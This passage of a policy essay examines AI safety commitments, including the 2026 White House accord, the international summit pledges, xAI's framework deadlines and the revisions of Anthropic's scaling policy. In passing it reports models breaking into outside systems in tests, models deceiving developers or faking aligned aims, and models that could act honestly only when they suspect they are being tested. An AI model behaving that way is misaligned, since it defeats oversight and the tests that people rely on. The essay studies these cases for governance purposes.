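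Despite its name, the accord applies to today's AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord is unrelated to OpenAI's proposed limits on AI that surpasses people.

The companies agreed that anyone training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

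1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
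4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies were responding to a danger that had already arrived. In the preceding months, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models got into outside systems. The companies' directors could ask their own staff what had gone wrong that summer, whereas OpenAI's leaders had to imagine a distant catastrophe when they wrote the Charter in 2018.

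The third layer is the most important change from 2023. An auditor with access to confidential material can check security work that academics could not see. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord does not require the board to publish anything, so the public might never learn what the auditor found.

Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation for the leading developers.

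The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks gave Trump credit for companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, judged it a positive step in many ways but thought other questions about governing advanced AI remained open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

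### A bill for mandatory reviews

Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some safety measures compulsory. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new advanced model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security.

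These deadlines start from an event, so they work even when nobody can predict when it will happen. A lawmaker doesn't have to guess when a dangerous model will appear, because the 45 days apply to every release. If-then commitments can set deadlines the same way. For example, a company that promises to act when a model crosses a threshold could also promise to announce the crossing within 72 hours and have the safeguard ready within 30 days.

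Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and said that Congress should not legislate hastily. He was working with members of both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic AI risks. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for enormous stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price.

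The objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted, and none of the six companies made it. But the accord may have helped them avoid regulation. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to any legislation and spoke approvingly of the industry's "statement of principles". If a voluntary promise gives politicians a reason to wait, the companies benefit as soon as they sign it, as in the cheap-talk account. However, a sincere company could also want good internal controls and no new regulator.

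### The dates added in December

The September text left companies free to start whenever they liked. On December 3 they met the administration's AI task force and agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the five steps, which apply to the same companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
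| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these deadlines had passed by December 6, 2026, so it was too early to judge whether the companies had kept to them.

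Before December 3, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking, but from January 1 a company without one is late. The first deadlines also leave little room for the procrastination that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe, because they fall only four weeks after the meeting.

The companies promised to hire an auditor, but Stan points out that the audit itself has no deadline. A company could sign a contract on December 31, let the auditor begin in the summer and receive the report in 2028 without missing any deadline. The five steps also don't specify which models the auditor will examine, what standard the auditor will apply or whether anyone outside the company will see the result.

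Another problem is that the internal standards and the board committee's review of compliance are both due by January 31. A company could finish its standards on January 30 and have the committee review compliance the next day. An auditor hired on December 31 would have had at most a month to work. The first board meetings may therefore have little to examine except plans.

Some steps are also worded more strongly than others. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor, and "committed" to having the standards in place. For the board review, they only "will aim" to have the committee meet. A company whose committee first meets in March could say it had aimed for January. The standards are internal, so each company may be able to meet that deadline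 by writing down rules it already follows, just as some companies with 2020 emissions targets may have chosen easy ones.

The companies seem likely to meet most of these dates, because the steps are cheap for businesses of this size, the deadlines are close, and the White House has published them. Anthropic finished its method for finding jailbreaks almost three months before its own deadline, which also carried no penalty for being late. If all six companies have auditors in January, that will fit equally well with the idea that people keep promises that are due soon and the idea that they keep promises that cost little.

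The accord sets no deadline for its expensive part, the companies' agreement to fix the problems that their controls and auditors identify. A serious problem might mean delaying a release or withdrawing a model that earns billions of dollars. Nobody can schedule such fixes in advance, because nobody knows what an auditor will find, but the companies could have promised to fix any serious fault within a set number of days after the auditor reports it, and to keep the model off the market until then.

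## International summit commitments from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments promised little that anyone could check. Companies promised more, especially in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to publish safety frameworks linking dangerous capabilities in their models to the safeguards they would apply. They had less than nine months to do it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks tolerable, but that promise had no date, and keeping it could mean giving up a company's main product.

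### Bletchley and early access for testers

At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they resolved to identify shared risks, support scientific research, and develop policies suited to their own circumstances. A government could hardly break these promises, because almost any work on AI would satisfy them. The countries met again in 2024, as the declaration had anticipated.

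Four leading developers made a more concrete commitment to let the British government's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Distance doesn't explain the delay well, since the offer applied to the companies' next models. But the offer had no deadline, and early testing can hold up a launch or expose trade secrets. Less than six months had passed, so some companies may still have been negotiating the terms.

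The institute later tested models from other companies too. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a report on its Grok 4 model that described the institute's tests. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, xAI removed the institute's name within two days without announcing the change. In the revised report, xAI still claimed that outside testing had found Grok 4 less capable than a professional hacker, but readers could not tell who had done the testing or that a government had been involved.

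### The thresholds governments meant to share

On May 22, 2024, at the end of the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. These would mark the point at which a model's abilities become severely dangerous without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* cites evading human oversight and helping people make chemical or biological weapons as examples of such abilities. The ministers set themselves "the ambition" of developing proposals to discuss before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China attended but did not sign.

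The governments had almost the same deadline as the companies but had produced less when it arrived. The statement that countries signed in Paris set no thresholds.

By then, Britain and the United States had new governments. The Conservatives, who had hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul, lost office in July 2024, and Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit. The new governments had not chosen the ambition and may not have shared it. The wording also made the ambition easy to abandon, because a government that had sent colleagues a single discussion paper could say it had fulfilled an ambition to develop proposals.

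### What the companies signed in Seoul

The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, a day before the ministers' agreement. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish its framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, give specific examples, and explain what the company would do if a model reached those thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

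The companies also reaffirmed eight practices, including attacking their own models and protecting model weights, that closely match promises some of them had made to the White House in 2023. This part of the Seoul text added almost nothing for those companies.

Publishing a framework takes only a few employees and some legal advice, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has done it. Keeping the promise not to build could be very expensive, and each company decides for itself when that promise applies. It sets the thresholds, tests its own models, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The text encourages companies to consult governments and outside evaluators but does not let either overrule them.

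A company can also change its thresholds. Suppose it considers a model too dangerous if the model usefully answers more than 5% of questions about making weapons, and its next model answers 8%. The company could improve its safeguards or cancel the release. It could also raise the limit to 10% and publish its reasons, since the Seoul text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as they explain the changes. A company can therefore avoid breaking its promise not to build a dangerous model by raising its threshold just before a launch.

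Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI risks that countries backed at Bletchley, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany it.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. METR, the independent evaluator, keeps a list of the frameworks they have published, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Combined with METR's periodic reports, it gives the following picture of the twenty signatories at the end of 2025:

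| Status | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing in Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | |
| Published one between the Seoul summit and March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a draft in February 2025 and a finished version in August | xAI | |
| Published a related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung | |
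| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Eleven of the twenty therefore had a finished framework by the deadline or within weeks of it, one finished six months late, and eight never produced one that METR counts. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test, grading the original sixteen on whether they had fulfilled every part of the Seoul promise, including the thresholds. The Midas Project (2025) announced on February 19 that ten had not publicly done so. Six of those ten received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B−. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, describes the same results as six companies fully compliant,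 four partly compliant and six falling short.

The two counts are consistent. In METR's list, ten of the original sixteen companies have a framework or had a draft by March 2025, and six do not. If those six are the ones that received an F, four of the other ten had published something that did not meet the full promise. Meta and xAI had both published a document but fell short. So ten of the sixteen complied if publishing a document is enough, but only six did if the document must meet the full promise.

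The numbers hardly changed over the following year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies in March 2025, and its December update listed the same twelve. In July 2026, about seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

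Cost is unlikely to explain a missing framework, since smaller companies such as Magic wrote one. Some of the eight may have felt that the promise barely applied to them. Inflection, for example, had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, and no longer competed to build the most advanced models. Mistral still competed, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders play down severe risks. A company that doubts a danger may sign to please two governments and then see no reason to do the work, especially when nobody will punish it for failing to.

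None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had published a framework by the end of 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers that did not sign, had none in July 2026. Signing made no visible difference among these five companies. The companies may have relied on domestic arrangements instead, since China's own AI Safety Commitments reflect the Seoul ones (Wilhelm 2025, *AI Policy Corner*).

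### xAI's draft and its second deadline

xAI met the Paris deadline with a document marked "Draft" on every page. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development". Nobody working on a model at the time therefore had to follow it. Most of the thresholds were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology. The company said it would choose the real numbers in a later version, which it planned to release within three months.

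That gave xAI until about May 10, 2025, to set the thresholds it had promised. It missed this deadline too. In July it released Grok 4, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. xAI dated its finished framework August 20, more than three months after its own deadline and more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

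In the new version, xAI promised to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. In one MASK example, the tester asks a model whether San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths, first neutrally and then while the model plays a marketing assistant trying to attract visitors. Conflicting answers count as a lie.

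A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI argued the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The framework contained no exception for coding models. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, which was closer to the limit.

The limit was already generous. The AI Lab Watch post argues that the test measures the wrong thing, because a model pursuing hidden goals could behave honestly whenever it suspected a test, and that 50% would be far too high even if the test measured the right thing. The post also notes that Grok 4 scored well above the draft's example limits for hacking skill. The finished version omits those limits. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI dropped them because they had become inconvenient or because it had decided to rely on safeguards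 instead of on its models being incapable of harm.

Distance can explain only part of this history. xAI's draft covered only models it had not yet started, so the company could agree to rules without changing its current plans. This fits the idea that distant promises are easier to make. But the limit on lying was specific, public and only a week old when xAI released a model that exceeded it. Since so little time had passed, xAI more likely released the model because it was ready and nobody outside the company could stop it.

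xAI has continued to revise its framework. xAI stated in a version of December 30, 2025, that it complied with California's new law on advanced AI, which took effect two days later and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A further version, from xAI (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026. The Seoul promise can't take much credit for frameworks that companies must now publish by law.

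### The promise not to build

In its December 2025 report, METR also checks whether each framework has conditions for halting a model's development or deployment. The companies had promised in Seoul to halt both if necessary.

| Conditions in the framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| For halting development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| For halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
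| For halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework, but only six included both kinds of halt. The other companies were still committed to what they left out, because they had agreed to it in Seoul. But without a stated condition, neither their staff nor outsiders would know when a company was supposed to stop.

By July 2026, four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute did not assess the other two, Microsoft and G42.

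Even where a condition exists, it may be too loose to test. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice from every other framework would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Companies could therefore write much stronger frameworks using only existing practices. The Future of Life Institute also gave low grades for safety frameworks, including a D for xAI and a D− for Z.ai, which had not published one.

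The part of the Seoul promise that had a deadline has the better record, but it was also much easier to carry out and to check. The Seoul text can't be used to test fairly whether distance made the difference, because it contains no promise that was both as hard to keep as not building a model and due as soon as the frameworks.

### When compliance means little

A good record of keeping promises may only show that the promises were easy to keep. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in their 1996 paper *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They were replying to scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that countries keep most of their treaties even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. These scholars attributed most breaches to unclear wording or a lack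 of resources, so they thought countries needed advice and clearer rules more than penalties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered that countries mostly sign treaties that ask little of them. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes a country depart from what it would have done otherwise. The deeper the agreement, the more a country can gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to prevent it. If most agreements were shallow, one would therefore expect high compliance even without enforcement.

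Suppose a government would test ten AI models a year without any agreement. Each extra test costs 1 unit, and breaking a promise damages its reputation by the equivalent of 5 units. If it promises 11 tests, it will run them, because breaking the promise would save only 1 unit. If it promises 40, breaking the promise would save 30 units, so it will run only ten. Other countries would need to add a penalty of more than 25 units to make it keep the larger promise. Every country would keep the 11-test agreement, but each would add only one test, fewer than the ten added by a government that broke a promise of 40 by running 20.

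Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). They therefore met the publication deadline without doing anything new. They count as compliant, but the summit did not cause them to publish. At most, it caused the seven other original signatories that METR counted by March 2025 to do so.

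The Paris summit deadline probably led three companies to publish their safety frameworks sooner. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which stores a copy of METR's list, dates Meta's framework to February 3, 2025, and Microsoft's to February 8. The file name of xAI's draft gives the date as February 10, the first day of the summit. The three companies are unlikely to have finished in the same eight days by coincidence, though they might have published eventually without a deadline.

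The promise not to build is much deeper, and the theory of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom predicts that it will be harder to keep. A company could lose billions of dollars by cancelling a model, while the Seoul text sets no penalty for releasing one. Yet until a model crosses the threshold, every signatory complies without doing anything, so a distant if-then commitment can appear to be kept for years before anyone has to make a sacrifice.

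The argument is weaker when applied to a single case, because measuring an agreement's depth requires knowing what a country or company would have done without it, which nobody can observe. A sceptic can therefore call any kept promise shallow after the event. As with the White House promises, the more useful evidence comes from before the signing and from companies that never signed.

### Paris and New Delhi

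Governments should have used the Paris summit, on February 10 and 11, 2025, to ask companies about their frameworks. Wilhelm observes that speakers emphasised AI's benefits instead of its risks, which raised doubts about the future of the Seoul commitments. About 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding statement calling for AI to be inclusive, sustainable and safe.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, though both had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

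The American and British governments refused to sign even though signing required no action, so it must have had some political disadvantage for them. The American government wanted less regulation, while the British government said it wanted a more specific text.

The United States and the United Kingdom were again among the signatories in New Delhi in February 2026, when more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed several voluntary initiatives, but contained no concrete obligations. AI companies separately made voluntary promises to share anonymised statistics on how people use their products and to improve testing in more languages. Both promises take little effort to keep and help companies that want to sell AI around the world.

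The number of countries signing grew from 28 at Bletchley to more than 80 at New Delhi, not counting international organisations, partly because later hosts invited more countries. But a text that requires nothing can also attract governments with opposite views. The Seoul statement on thresholds, the most specific of the four government agreements, was signed by the fewest countries, and China did not sign it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would count wider participation as progress only if governments also began to do something they would not otherwise have done.

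### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, as the United Nations General Assembly opened its annual debates, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They included Bengio, several Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and they wanted these limits to be practical and strongly enforced.

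This was a request to governments, so they would not be breaking a promise if they missed the deadline. The request was for a date and a means of enforcement, which the summit texts had mostly lacked. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, had made a similar appeal at the time of the Seoul summit, calling it vital to get international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous.

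Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement by early December 2026, with less than four weeks left. The New Delhi declaration, five months after the call, did not contain one. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of them attached heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody offered to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

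A company gives up little right away by endorsing a pause on these terms, since it has to stop only if its rivals do. It may still be sincere about the conditions, because a company that pauses alone could lose its place to a less careful one. But if every company waits for a treaty and governments wait for the industry to agree on workable limits, none of them has to act.

Governments could still meet the deadline with a shallow agreement. For example, they could forbid AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, one of the uses that supporters of the call wanted to rule out. The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, so a new promise would require little more of either country. A limit on the capabilities of companies' next models would require far more, and governments would need some way to inspect data centres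 and penalise companies that exceeded the limit.

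## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. The company put the first set of stricter safeguards in place when it thought it might need them, but withdrew its promises about the later sets before they came due.

### The argument for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky made the general case for such promises in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), before he joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. Even the best models of 2024 could not yet help anyone make weapons of mass destruction, but Karnofsky thought their abilities might change quickly and unpredictably. A conditional promise would let companies and governments prepare without slowing harmless work.

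Karnofsky also expected much broader support for pausing under certain conditions than for pausing immediately. He wrote this in an earlier essay, quoted in the discussion of his 2026 LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Someone who expects dangerous models in two years and someone who expects them in 30 will disagree about a pause today, but they can still agree that a company should stop if its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

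But the two may expect very different costs. Suppose a pause would cost a company $100 million. A director who sees an 80% chance of needing one faces an expected cost of $80 million, while a director who sees a 5% chance faces an expected cost of $5 million. The second director can sign in good faith and still balk if a pause is needed and the company has to bear the full $100 million. Adding conditions to a commitment broadens agreement partly by attracting people who don't expect the conditions to be met.

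The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what people would have promised in 2020. They might have agreed to pause if an AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and the post concludes that companies should now pause. These conditions are easy to choose in hindsight, and nobody can know whether companies would have agreed to them. Still, the example shows that a condition that once sounded alarming can be met without companies treating it as a reason to stop.

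Karnofsky foresaw that careful companies might keep their promises while careless ones rushed ahead. So he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a developer outside the arrangement was close to building more capable models.

### The first version

Anthropic's 2023 policy applied this idea through its AI Safety Levels. For example, a model that could help someone make a dangerous weapon would need level-three safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

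Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and to leave a margin for error, so that it would notice a model approaching a threshold before the model crossed it. Levels four and above were still undefined, but the company planned to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. That would have made a distant, vague promise specific before the company had to keep it.

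Anthropic later said it had hoped the policy would make its own teams work faster on safeguards, by requiring them before a model could launch. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that governments might turn it into law. It recognised that one company would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, but hoped that by the time they were needed, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

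Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required large developers to publish such frameworks.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less capable than it was. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the promised margin. It judged that these lapses had created little risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. Few companies would have published such a list, but Anthropic also responded to a missed three-month deadline by extending it to six months.

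### How the policy loosened before level three

The second version, of October 2024, kept the promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also gave Anthropic a broader right to relax those safeguards because of what competitors did. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, trace this competitor clause through the versions (Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*):

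| Version | How competitors affected Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
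| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic starts from lower safeguards and promises stricter ones only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have them too |

Unlike the 2023 clause, which covered something close to a war, the 2024 clause could apply in an ordinary year. Any company that released a similar model with weaker protection might trigger it. Anthropic had therefore made its promise conditional on its competitors, in a footnote that was easy to miss, 16 months before it removed the pause.

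Version 2.0 also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help, which had been one of the original triggers. Anthropic would instead test such a model further and speed up its preparations. The company had come to believe that the ability, at the level it had first described, did not justify level three.

Version 2.1, of March 31, 2025, dropped the promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below it. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added detail about some later thresholds, including two for AI that speeds up AI research. But Anthropic dropped the earlier promise less than two months before it brought in level three, when a commitment to define level four in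 advance would have been most useful.

On May 14, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the level-three security standard again. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats Anthropic had to guard against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

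Anthropic narrowed its promise when it was about to have to keep it. It argued that the main danger at level three was that many ordinary users would get past a model's safeguards and ask for help with weapons, and that a few employees who might be able to steal the model added little to that danger. This is plausible, but it would have been just as true when Anthropic wrote the stricter standard.

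### A promise kept

Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level-three safeguards. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in tests the model had been better than earlier ones at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had not established that the model needed the safeguards, which it called "precautionary and provisional", but applied them because it could not clearly rule out the risk.

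For this level, Anthropic had built classifiers, separate AI systems that read what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. It combined them with restrictions on access, rewards for people who found weaknesses, and tighter security for the model's weights. Karnofsky later emphasised how much effort the protections had taken. Anthropic describes their cost to the company as reasonable.

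Anthropic accepted the burden of its promise while still uncertain whether the promise had been triggered, although it could have argued that the evidence was too weak. That is hard to explain if the policy was only empty talk, though Anthropic also had a reputation for safety to protect. Because it narrowed the security standard, Anthropic did not do everything it had promised, but it kept most of the promise.

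The promise to pause was never tested in a similar way. The safeguards were ready at release, so Anthropic did not have to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

### The threshold before the rewrite

By early 2026, Anthropic was close to another threshold. Under version 2.1, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company would require an "affirmative case", a document identifying the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

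Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the threshold with a more distant one, which a model would reach when it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The policy also turned the affirmative case into a recommendation that all leading developers make a strong argument for safety. It kept some of the case's content in a separate promise to report on models' capacity for sabotage.

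### What version 3.0 took away and added

Anthropic's new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised unconditionally to maintain its level-three protections. RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of model weights from one to five, and the fourth grade is meant to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic's old policy had required roughly this grade at the company's next security level. The new policy recommends it for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

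The pause clause went too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, contains two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead.
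- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind. Competition to build the most advanced models is intense, so this may well be the usual situation. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear enough. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't say what would persuade it.

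In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some that it uses only internally, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and an independent trust that oversees Anthropic's mission must approve the report. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, outsiders must review it. The company also publicly grades its progress on the non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it.

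Most of the roadmap's target dates are near, and Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects by April 2026. The public can therefore check more this year under the new policy than under the old one, but has less to rely on if a model turns out to be dangerous.

### Why Anthropic says a lone pause could backfire

According to Anthropic, what matters to society is the combined risk from all AI developers. If one company stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that stopped may also lose influence over policy and the ability to do safety research on the best models.

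The argument depends on how likely a pause is to let a competitor take the lead. Suppose that the leader's model determines the risk, that Anthropic's next model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, which a pause would reduce to 1%, and that a less careful competitor's model carries a 6% chance. If the competitor takes the lead during the pause with probability q, the overall risk is 1% × (1 − q) + 6% × q, which is below 2% only if q is under 20%. With these invented numbers, a pause makes the world safer if it is short and the company is far ahead, but more dangerous if it is long and the race is close.

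The result changes if both companies will release their models anyway, because their risks then add up and Anthropic's pause reduces the total whatever the competitor does. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is the more careful company, which any competitor could claim about itself. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

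Anthropic's second reason is that a company has a strong incentive not to admit that a threshold has been crossed if admitting it means having to pause. This incentive matters most when test results are ambiguous, as they were in Anthropic's tests of biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory study was also inconclusive. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

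Level three is a counterexample, since Anthropic accepted that level's safeguards without conclusive evidence. But those safeguards were affordable and ready, and the company could still release its model. It would be much more tempted to give itself the benefit of the doubt if the alternative were a pause with no clear end.

Anthropic could instead have defined levels four and five loosely enough to comply easily, but it decided that this would betray the policy's purpose. That decision was more honest than keeping a safeguard in name only.

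### Whether Anthropic had promised more than it meant

Many people had understood the original policy as a firm promise. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic could not back out of it, and accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments.

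In the LessWrong discussion, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and had told the critic to hold Anthropic to it. If the promise had depended on competitors from the start, the critic argued, Anthropic should have said so plainly. The critic also objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

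The text gives each side some support. Version 2.2 opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. The exception appears only in a footnote, but a careful reader in late 2024 could have found it. The exception in the first version was so narrow that it is a much weaker defence of what employees said in 2023 and most of 2024.

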